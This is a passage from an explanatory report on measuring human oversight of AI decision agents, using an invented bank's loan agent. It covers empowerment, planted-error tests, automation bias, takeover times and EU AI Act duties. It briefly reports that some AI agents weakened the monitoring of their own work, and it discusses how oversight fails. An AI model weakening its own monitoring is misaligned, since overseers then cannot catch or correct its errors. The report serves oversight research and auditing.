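| 1 | 69% | 87% accurate | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 87% | 69% accurate | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 87% | 87% accurate | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 69% | 87% accurate | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 69% | Equally discerning, but overcautious | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Across the six conditions, the predicted and measured scores have a correlation of 0.98, so the model ranks the conditions well. This does not show that its predictions are accurate, because a correlation across only six averages can be high even when the errors are large. The measured score rose by only about 0.6 for each rise of 1 in the predicted score.

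The largest errors came from people with poor judgement who had a superior aid. They should have left nearly everything to it, but they relied on it too little and had more than three times the predicted influence. Together, the person and the aid were worse at telling the items apart than the aid was alone, so these students would have done better by obeying the signal every time. Douer and Meyer put this down to people overestimating their own ability. In this case, more human influence led to worse decisions, so a bank should not simply try to raise its officer's score. (In other settings people defer to machines too readily, which is known as automation bias.)

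People relied on the overcautious aid much less than on the other aid, as the model predicted, even though it could tell the items apart equally well. This was because its red signal was wrong about half the time. Similarly, if the bank's supplier tuned the agent to recommend refusal at the slightest doubt, a sensible officer would need to reverse more of its refusals.

The students also rated their own contribution on a questionnaire. Their average ratings correlated with the measured scores at 0.943, but depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on what they had actually contributed. An officer who is impressed by the agent might therefore underestimate their own part in the decisions, so the bank should calculate the score from its records and not rely only on the officer's own rating.

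Most participants were engineering students doing a very simple task, and they learned after every item whether they had been right. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, so has much less opportunity to learn when to trust the agent. The experiments support the model's general prediction about relative ability, but the bank can't use their numbers to predict its own officer's score.

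### Empowerment

An officer who signs everything has a causal responsibility of zero, whether or not the override works. To find out whether it works, an assessor has to measure what the officer could do. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a measure of this for animals and robots. One inspiration was the board game Othello, in which players improved their strategy by seeking positions that left them more moves.

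Counting possible actions is not enough, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore defined empowerment as the most information that available actions could carry into later states:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is an action or sequence of actions, *S* is what the agent senses afterwards, and *I* is their mutual information. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing the actions. Klyubin and colleagues stress that mutual information is symmetrical, so it can't show which of two variables affects the other. Taking the maximum assumes that the agent can choose its actions freely, which gives the measure a causal direction. Engineers call the same quantity channel capacity and use it to describe the most information a noisy line can carry.

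If the loan officer can approve or refuse and the choice always takes effect, empowerment is one bit per file. Now suppose a software fault turns some choices into their opposite. If this happens with probability *q* for both choices, empowerment is

1 − [−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)]

The officer's empowerment is 0.71 bits if 5% of choices fail to take effect, and only 0.28 bits if 20% fail. The loss is so large because nobody knows which choices failed, so every outcome becomes less reliable evidence of what the officer chose. At 50%, the outcome doesn't depend on the choice, and empowerment is zero. If only overrides fail, empowerment is higher, at 0.86 bits for a 5% failure rate and 0.62 bits for 20%. An assessor should therefore test both overrides and agreements.

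Extra options increase the officer's empowerment only if they lead to different results. Adding a third button that sent the file back with a corrected income figure would raise it from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, while adding a second refuse button would leave it at 1 bit.

The original definition counts only influence that the agent can perceive. Making a particular neuron fire, for example, doesn't count if only a neurosurgeon would notice. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) describes empowerment as the options "available and visible" to an organism. By this standard, an officer who never learns whether the bank sent the letter they chose has no empowerment over which letter is sent, even if the bank always sends the one they chose. The bank can fix this by showing officers the final outcome.

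### Influence used and influence available

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that empowerment depends on the situation, the surroundings and the possible actions, but not on what a person usually does. It measures how much influence a person has available, while causal responsibility measures how much they use. The assessor can compare the two in the same units by leaving *H*(*X*|*Y*) in bits instead of dividing it by *H*(*X*). In the following invented cases, the agent again recommends refusing 20% of applicants and every choice an officer makes takes effect, so each officer has one bit of influence available per file.

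| What the officer does | Reversals in 1,000 files | Causal responsibility | Influence used, bits per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses 1%, half each way | 10 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Reverses 5%, half each way | 50 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Flips a coin | About 500 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverses everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The officer who signs everything has the full bit of influence available but uses none of it. If the bank found that this officer was missing mistakes, it would have to give the officer more time or a reason to look, since the button already works. Training would not help if the officer kept trying to override the agent without success, because the override would not be working.

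An officer should not aim to use all the influence available, because only an officer who decides by flipping a coin would do so. But a wide gap between the influence available and the influence used means the bank is relying on a power that nobody has exercised recently.

### Applying empowerment to people assisted by AI

The maximum is difficult to calculate for anything more complex than a pair of buttons. Recent work has often used "effective empowerment" instead, which is the mutual information given how people actually behave. Despite its name, this is closer to the influence people use than to the influence available to them. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, 2025) give the example of two people in locked rooms, one of whom has a key, and say that this person has more effective empowerment even if they choose not to leave. That is true of the maximum,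 but under their formula for effective empowerment, a key that nobody uses would make no difference.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. When programmers type something predictable, their typing carries little information about what the program will become, so they lose little influence if the assistant types it for them. Ellis and colleagues used a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation was, and trained the assistant to complete the longest stretch that stayed above a probability threshold, then stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer.

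In a double-blind study, 18 people tried this assistant and an untrained version limited to short suggestions, and 78% said they would prefer to use the trained one. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, against 333), and they were about half as long. People may have preferred it just because it interrupted them less, and the study did not measure how much influence they had over the finished program. Still, the design would suit the bank, where the agent could fill in names and account numbers but leave the officer to decide whether an irregular income is good enough.

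Giving one person more influence can take it away from another. Yang and colleagues simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of 25 squares, with boxes that could block the way. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. Depending on what the assistant could do, this happened in 27% to 56% of layouts when they trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, and in 49% to 96% when they trained it to work out and serve the user's goal. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander.

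Training the assistant to raise both people's empowerment helped many of the bystanders, but the user reached fewer goals. The percentages come from simulated people in a tiny world, so they do not measure how often this happens in real life. They suggest that the bank should also check how the agent affects applicants. An agent that closed incomplete files early would make the officer's queue easier to manage but give applicants fewer chances to send in a missing payslip.

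### Whether people get what they want

Influence is of little use to people if it does not help them reach their goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connected the two through "goal revelation", which is how much an observer could learn from the course of events about which goal a person was pursuing. They proved that

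floor set by goals attained ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence used ≤ empowerment

The floor on people's influence rises with their chances of attaining each goal they might have. So people who can reliably get what they want must have influence, but people can also have influence without being able to get what they want. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. One assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person flip seven switches that affect none of them, which gives an empowerment of 9 bits. Another assistant makes every goal attainable but gives only 3.7 bits. An assessor who looked only at empowerment would choose the first assistant.

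Goal revelation can mislead too. If someone secretly swapped the officer's "approve" and "refuse" buttons, an observer who knew about the swap would still learn as much as before from each letter about what the officer wanted, even though the officer would never get the intended result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 simulated environments that excluded both problems. Even there, empowerment and goal revelation agreed on the best of 50 situations only 58% of the time.

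Their most practical result is a lower limit on goal revelation that an assessor can calculate from records of use. It needs only *P*, the share of cases in which people got what they were trying to get, and *Q*, the share in which they would have got it by chance:

goal revelation ≥ *P* log₂(*P*/*Q*) + (1 − *P*) log₂((1 − *P*)/(1 − *Q*))

The formula assumes that each goal is equally likely. Suppose a loan officer may want to approve a loan, refuse it, ask for another document or refer the file to a colleague, and each file ends in exactly one of these ways, so *Q* is 25%. If the officer gets the intended result in 90% of files, the limit is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. If a software update reduces that success rate to 60%, the limit falls to 0.40 bits, and the bank has a warning that its officers are losing influence.

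The bank should also monitor *P* itself. If the officer never got the intended result, the formula would give 0.42 bits, slightly more than for a system that works 60% of the time, because consistent failure also gives information about what the officer wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training an AI system to raise the number of bits, since that would corrupt the measurement.

The records must also show what the officer wanted, which a click on "approve" or "refuse" may not reveal. If an officer wants to correct an income figure but has no button for it, that wish will not be recorded. The bank should therefore ask its officers which options are missing before it draws up the list of goals.

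## Testing whether people notice problems and act in time

The loan officer has full influence over every file but can still sign a wrong refusal if they don't notice the mistake. The bank therefore has to measure how often its staff notice faults and how long they take to act on them. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for checking AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs direct testing because it may fail, for example when reviewers have too much work, lack information or are asked for approval at the wrong step.

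### The stages of an intervention

An intervention works only if the problem is visible, someone notices it, understands it and acts on it, and the action takes effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions that cover these stages. To monitor a system, overseers must have the right information in time, be able to pick out the relevant cues, and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that deals with the risk must be available at that moment.

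Suppose the bank plants the payslip error in 100 files among its officers' ordinary work. (These results, like all the bank's figures, are invented.)

| Stage | What the bank records | Files still on track |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Whether the screen gave access to the payslip before sign-off | 96 |
| Noticed | Whether the officer opened the payslip and marked the income figure | 60 |
| Understood | The officer's own account of what was wrong | 54 |
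| Acted on | What the officer did, and when | 50 |
| Took effect | Whether the refusal letter stayed unsent | 49 |

The officers stopped 49 of the 100 errors, far short of the 90 in their control claim. A test of the last stage alone would have given 49 out of 50, or 98%. Noticing is the weakest stage, but even if the officers noticed every error, they would stop only about 78 if the later stages worked as well as before. To reach 90, the bank would have to improve those stages too.

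Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting who monitors which signals, how often, how they judge the risk and what they may do about it. When the researchers applied it to a hiring system, they found that two official overseers might each leave the job to the other. At the bank, an officer might assume that the manager watches for patterns across files, while the manager assumes that the officer reads the files.

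The agent itself can cause the first stage to fail. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, an officer sees "income £700 a month" and has nothing to compare it with. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work. The bank should therefore take its records from software that the agent cannot change.

The available actions matter for the later stages. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) uses "intervenability" for a system whose interface supports the various useful ways to intervene. An intervention in this sense changes what the system does for a limited time or in one case, and then the AI resumes. A user might reject a decision, modify it, or change the data or rules behind it. The interface should show the information the user needs, suggest possible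 steps, and make each step quick to start, finish and undo. The loan officer could then change "monthly" to "weekly" and have the agent recalculate the debt ratio, instead of just declining to sign.

The intervention ends by itself, so nobody can forget to switch the system back. At the bank this is also a weakness, because the agent would misread the next weekly payslip the same way. Herrmann accepts that people who have to intervene routinely should replace or reconfigure the system. The bank should count the officers' corrections and send them to someone who can fix the agent.

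### Sensitivity and threshold

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before they speak up. An officer who returns a faulty file scores a hit, and one who returns a sound file raises a false alarm. If *H* is the share of faulty files returned, *F* is the share of sound files returned, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

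sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A sensitivity of zero means the officer cannot tell faulty files from sound ones. A high threshold means the officer returns a file only on strong evidence.

| Officer | Faulty files returned | Sound files returned | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 60% | 1% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| C | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.3 |

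If the bank counted only the errors caught, A and C would tie and B would come last. But B is as good as A at telling files with errors from files without them, and could catch more errors by returning files more readily. C catches errors largely by returning almost half of all files, and needs better information or training.

The best threshold depends on how common faults are and what mistakes cost. If *p* is the share of faulty files, an officer who wants to keep the total cost down should return a file when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty file as from a sound one, where

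β = (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

Suppose one file in 100 is faulty, rechecking a sound file costs £10, and missing a faulty one costs £990. Then β is 1, and an officer with a sensitivity of 2.5 should catch 89% of the faults. If the supplier improves the agent until only one file in 1,000 is faulty, β rises to about 10, and the same officer should catch only 63%. The catch rate falls because returning a doubtful file has become less worthwhile, even though the officer is as skilled and attentive as before. A falling catch rate is therefore weak evidence that officers are getting worse, and the bank should check whether their sensitivity has fallen too.

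### Planting known errors

Real faults are rare, and the bank doesn't know about the ones its officers miss, so it has to plant some itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls these planted faults "canaries". The bank could run a test as follows.

1. Copy closed applications and change one document in each, so that it contradicts the recommendation. Use several kinds of fault, because an officer who looks for weekly payslips may miss a forged bank statement.
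2. Ask two experienced colleagues to confirm that an officer could find each fault from the documents, and that a comparison set of files is sound.
3. Put the files into the ordinary queue and block any letters that result.
4. Record how far each file gets through the stages, how long each stage takes, and how often the officer returns a sound file.

The bank should plant only a few faulty files. If a third of the queue were faulty, β would fall and a sensible officer would return far more files than usual, so the test would overstate how many faults officers catch in ordinary work. Officers may know that the bank runs such tests, as long as they don't know which files are planted.

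Mitchell and colleagues warn that testing people with planted errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without doing the job better. An officer whose bonus depended on catching planted errors would have a reason to learn what planted files look like. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed planted error with a break, a change of task or retraining.

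They also list signs that are easier to collect, such as review times falling while approvals stay constant, or fewer disagreements with the agent. These signs are ambiguous, because officers also speed up as they get better at the job. If review time halves but the officer catches as many planted errors as before, the bank has no reason to worry.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite reason to doubt it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

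| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The percentages may be different in clinics, because the AI was simulated and clinics probably wouldn't keep using a product for long if three in ten of its suggestions were wrong. But the radiologists trusted bad suggestions after only ten good ones, and the bank's officers may do the same after seeing good ones for months.

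Another medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. It reports that correct AI advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, but it presumably means the odds, since otherwise accuracy without advice could not have been above 10%. Wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were with no advice, so in such cases a human reviewer who sees the AI's answer first does worse than one working alone.

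The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations that an AI system had supposedly suggested. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. If a bank's screen lets staff approve a loan recommendation with one click but requires a form to return it, that design makes automation bias more likely.

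### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

People may also lose the skill they need to spot an error. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before its introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Patients were not randomly assigned, so differences between the two groups or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. Still, the doctors were experienced, and the study measured how well they worked without the AI, as they would have to if it failed.

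Mitchell and colleagues claim more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can review them, and keeps asking for approval. The person tires, approves out of habit and gets less practice at the underlying work. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely.

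Evidence supports the individual steps, but nobody has yet shown the whole loop operating. Much of the evidence on skill comes from people who used AI for writing or diagnosis, and from developers' own reports of boredom. None of this shows how fast a loan officer's judgement would decline, or whether practice would restore it.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The reply is fair for a developer who gets a new coding agent every few months, but weaker for the bank, which decides when to upgrade its agent and could give its officers time to learn how each version fails.

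Design can make a large difference, at least to how quickly people act. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covered 51 studies, found that in cars that drive themselves part of the time, alerts cut the time people took to resume control by 64.7% and head-up displays cut it by 14.8%. Training may also improve people's judgement. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI when they are also trained to use it.

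Explanations from the AI are less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. If an agent explained its refusal with "debt payments are 129% of monthly income", the reason would be clear but false.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies for this decline, such as having people record their own view before they see the AI's, scheduling regular work without AI, giving people breaks, and removing targets that reward fast approval. The bank could have officers decide two files a day before seeing the recommendation, which would keep them in practice and show how well they judge loans alone. To test this, the bank could introduce it for a randomly chosen half of its officers and compare how well the two groups catch planted errors after three months.

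### Why feeling in control is poor evidence

The sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something, is unreliable, so asking officers whether they feel in control is a poor substitute for testing them, though it would be easier. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, a participant and a person secretly working for the experimenters together moved a pointer over a picture of small objects while the participant heard words through headphones. On some trials the secret helper forced the pointer to stop on a particular object, and the participant then rated how far they had intended the stop. Participants gave higher ratings when they had heard the object's name one or five seconds before the stop than when they had heard it 30 seconds before or one second after, even though the helper had caused the stop every time.

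The experiment involved a simple hand movement, so it does not measure how loan officers feel. But events in the officer's work follow the same order. The word "refuse" appears on the screen, the officer thinks about refusing, and a refusal follows. The officer could easily feel that the decision was their own, even if they would have signed whatever the screen showed. The students in Douer and Meyer's factory experiments likewise judged their own contribution partly by how good they thought the machine was.

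User satisfaction can mislead in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that users prefer AI models that agree with them and may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. A bank that surveyed its officers to choose their screen might therefore pick the one on which they catch the fewest errors. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Officers' opinions are still useful for finding obstacles. If an officer says the payslip is hard to open, for example, the bank can check this in a minute.

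### How car makers test drivers

Car safety engineers have the most developed methods for testing whether people act in time. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, rates each hazard by severity, how often drivers encounter the situation, and controllability, meaning the driver's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time. The standard has four controllability classes.

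- **C0:** drivers can generally control the situation.
- **C1:** at least 99% of drivers can avoid the harm.
- **C2:** between 90% and 99% can.
- **C3:** fewer than 90% can.

Under a European code of practice that the standard draws on, a manufacturer can support a C2 rating by testing 20 drivers, if all of them pass. The statistics are the same as for the stop button. If all *n* drivers pass, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of all drivers who would pass is 0.05^(1/*n*).

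| Drivers tested, all successful | Controllability supported |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 86%, usually given as 85% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |

So 20 successes support a figure slightly below the 90% at which C2 begins, and engineers have to make up the difference with other evidence or their own judgement. One failure in 20 trials would lower the figure to 78%.

The test needs different drivers because surprise wears off with repetition. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) found that people resumed control faster if they had already done so earlier in the experiment. The bank's test has the same problem. If one officer catches all 29 planted errors, the result supports a catch rate of 90% for that officer, provided that the first few errors did not put the officer on guard. At one planted file every two days, this also takes nearly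 three months. To draw a conclusion about its officers in general, the bank would need to test 29 of them with one planted file each, or 46 if it allowed one miss.

Testers also need to define what counts as a pass. In *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving* (Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2018), trained raters watch videos of drivers taking over and score each takeover from 1 to 10. A perfect takeover scores 1, driving errors such as crossing a lane marking score 4 to 6, endangering someone scores 7 to 9, and a collision scores 10. Reaction time alone would be misleading, because drivers with more time often react later but drive better. Raters count even a swerve that the driver could not have avoided, because the score is meant to judge the whole situation, not to blame the driver. The bank should similarly count an error that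 an overworked officer had no time to find.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the ISO 26262 classes assume an attentive driver. For driverless cars, they propose testing whether the car's own backup system takes over in time. Each test should record the conditions, the fault, the deadline, and the times at which the system detects the fault, starts to respond and reaches a safe state. The tester then reports the success rate with its confidence interval. The same records would also suit tests of human overseers. The conditions matter there too, because an officer who catches 90% of errors on quiet mornings might not do so with 60 files in the queue.

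### How long people take

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all of which used driving simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that these averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so takeover time depends partly on how much time people are given. Times were shorter in urgent situations and longer when the driver was holding a device or looking at something else.

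The average time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. Zhang and colleagues found that mean times were about 12% longer than medians, because a few people take much longer than the rest. If the times follow a lognormal curve, as such data often do, a mean of 2.72 seconds with this skew implies that one driver in 20 needs more than 5.3 seconds. One in 100 would need more than 7.4 seconds, which is longer than the seven seconds many studies give drivers.

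The first movement of the wheel is only the start of the driver's response, so Liang and colleagues define the time budget as the expected takeover time plus a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of six seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A longer budget is not always better, because drivers may treat a very early warning as a false alarm.

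Cars on the road can give drivers far too little time to take over. In tests of two vehicles, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that warnings came only about half a second before the car left its lane, which would have left a driver who relied on them almost no chance of reacting in time.

Some faults produce no warning. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* examined 28 steering failures that drivers had to notice for themselves. Drivers responded later to milder failures, and a listening task delayed them further. In simulations based on these results, at least about 1 in 100 drivers left the road before taking over. The payslip fault is a mild, silent failure because each refusal looks normal and nothing prompts the officer to check.

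### The bank's time budget

Suppose the bank lets its agent send routine letters directly, at 40 a minute, and a fault makes every letter wrong. The number sent before the halt is the sending rate multiplied by the total time of all the stages.

| Stage | Seconds | Wrong letters sent |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm appears on the manager's screen | 30 | 20 |
| The manager notices it | 60 | 40 |
| The manager works out what is wrong | 45 | 30 |
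| The manager decides, logs in and presses the button | 42 | 28 |
| The agent and its letter queue stop | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 180 | 120 |

If the engineer made the halt instantaneous, the bank would send two fewer wrong letters. If the bank can tolerate at most 20 wrong letters, it must stop sending them within 30 seconds. The manager would not have noticed anything by then, and no amount of training would change that.

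The bank could slow the agent to six letters a minute, which would limit the damage to 18 letters. It could also have the alarm stop the letters automatically, or hold each letter before it goes out. A three-minute hold would catch all 120, but only if the manager never responds more slowly than in this example. With a buffer in the same proportion as in the driving studies, the hold would be about ten minutes. The bank should use that only as a starting point, then replace it with a figure based on its own slowest responses.

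A hold helps only if someone notices the problem before the hold ends. With 60 files a day, if one applicant in eight is paid weekly and four out of five of those deserve a loan, the payslip fault causes six wrong refusals a day. If nobody notices for three working weeks, the bank will have sent 90 wrong refusals, and a ten-minute hold would not have stopped any of them.

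## Assessing legal authority and the organisation's power to use it

A loan officer who spots the payslip fault still needs the authority to act on it, and so does a manager who wants to stop the agent. Part of that authority comes from the law and part from the employer. The assessor has to look at both, because a bank can give its officers full authority in a policy document and then set workloads and bonuses that stop them from using it.

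The invented bank counts in pounds, but suppose it also lends to people in Ireland, so that EU law covers those loans. (All its figures are still invented.)

### When the EU's oversight rules apply

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). The bank's system stays in that class even if an officer signs each decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) treat human involvement as irrelevant to the classification because it doesn't change what the system is for, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

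Article 14 was due to apply to such systems from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it through an amending regulation, which National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the group that includes credit scoring. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. An assessor working in December 2026 can therefore take tests from the article but cannot yet find the bank in breach of it.

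The bank's agent may be exempt even in December 2027. According to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies to a system already in use on that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the supplier replaces the underlying model in 2028, the bank and its regulator could easily disagree about whether that is a significant design change. The bank should keep a dated record of every change to the model, the rules and the officer's screen.

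Companies often show that they comply with EU product law by following an official European standard, but the one on human oversight is unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg document dated July, lists the quality management standard as published and the human oversight standard as still in development. DIN, the German standards body, published a draft in August, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and took comments until 7 October. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations, decided that AI standards may skip the final vote if this round of comments goes well. They would then address the comments in the next version, so a weakness pointed out in October could remain in the first published standard. In November the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness about how these organisations work (European Ombudsman, *Commission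 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The DIN draft is already a useful guide to what a test should cover. It has separate headings for the time people have to react, overload, and testing for automation bias. It also distinguishes four powers that a single "override" button can make hard to tell apart: disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it, and bringing the system to a safe state. The bank's officer can disregard a recommendation, but nobody at the bank can reverse a refusal letter that has reached the applicant.

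### Article 14 as a set of tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor can work through a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists, or can run studies of whether overseers detect and correct errors. At the bank, an auditor would look for different evidence on every clause depending on the method.

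| Clause of Article 14 | What a checklist might accept | What a test would measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1: people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | The officer has a screen and a sign-off box | The share of planted errors that officers stop before the letter goes out |
| 2: oversight aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | A list of risks | Whether officers catch a planted case of each risk, and what they catch when they sign files in batches |
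| 3: oversight measures fit the risk, the autonomy and the context, and come from the provider, the user organisation or both | A contract that divides the tasks | Whether supplier and bank, asked separately, name the same person for each task |
| 4(a): overseers understand the system's abilities and limits and can detect anomalies | A training certificate | Whether officers can predict which of 20 files the agent will get wrong |
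| 4(b): overseers remain aware of automation bias | A slide in the training course | How officers judge matched faulty files with and without the agent's advice |
| 4(c): overseers interpret the output correctly | A user manual | Whether officers can say which documents a debt ratio of 129% came from |
| 4(d): overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output | A button for returning a file | What happened to the last 20 files that officers returned |
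| 4(e): overseers can interrupt the system and bring it to a safe state | A stop button | Repeated halts, including the state of half-read files afterwards |

A fifth paragraph, which doesn't apply to loans, requires two competent people to confirm each match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd.

The wording of the fourth paragraph makes it easier to treat compliance as a checklist. Providers must supply the system in a way that overseers "are enabled" to do all this, so a provider could comply even if the bank's officers never did any of it. Clause 4(b) is weaker still, because an officer can know about automation bias and keep signing off decisions as before. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, also examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for that bias between the provider and the organisation using the system.

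Testing has drawbacks that a checklist avoids. Langer and colleagues point out that it requires people trained in running studies, that results from one setting may not carry over to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding a study where the result is unclear. But the bank would clearly pass the checklist because it has the screen, the certificate, the manual and the button, so nobody would order the study that would reveal an officer who has stopped reading. It would be better to base the decision to run a study on how much harm a missed error could do.

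Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), goes further than most by proposing a test. Its non-binding guide to Article 14 recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system is made to produce some wrong outputs and the organisation records how its staff respond. AESIA would confine the mode to test environments, since a false output in live use could cause a real mistake. That precaution is sensible for an insulin pump, one of AESIA's two examples, but the bank's officers will probably read more carefully than usual if they know they are in a test environment. The bank's own planted files, with their letters blocked, avoid both this problem and the risk of a real mistake.

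AESIA also wants the system to log both the action it proposed and the one the person took. The bank needs these records to calculate its officers' causal responsibility. But the only documents about the forced-error mode in the guide's list of 32 are manuals describing it. The list doesn't include a record of how staff performed, so an organisation could complete it without learning whether anyone had noticed any of the errors.

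### The bank's duties as the user of the system

The bank is a "deployer" under the Act, and *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months.

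The bank would fail the first of these duties because the only manager with authority to stop the agent left in the spring. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of oversight. The bank's chart may well still show a lending manager, so an assessor should ring that manager's extension to check whether anyone still holds the post.

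Banks satisfy the Act's general duty to monitor a system by following the governance rules in financial services law, so an assessor also has to ask for the records kept under those rules. Banks still have to name competent overseers.

### Credit scores and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to the bank's Irish loans. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the law's examples. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision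 and insist that a human intervene.

The obvious way to get around the article is to put a person at the end of the process. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt with a version of this. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

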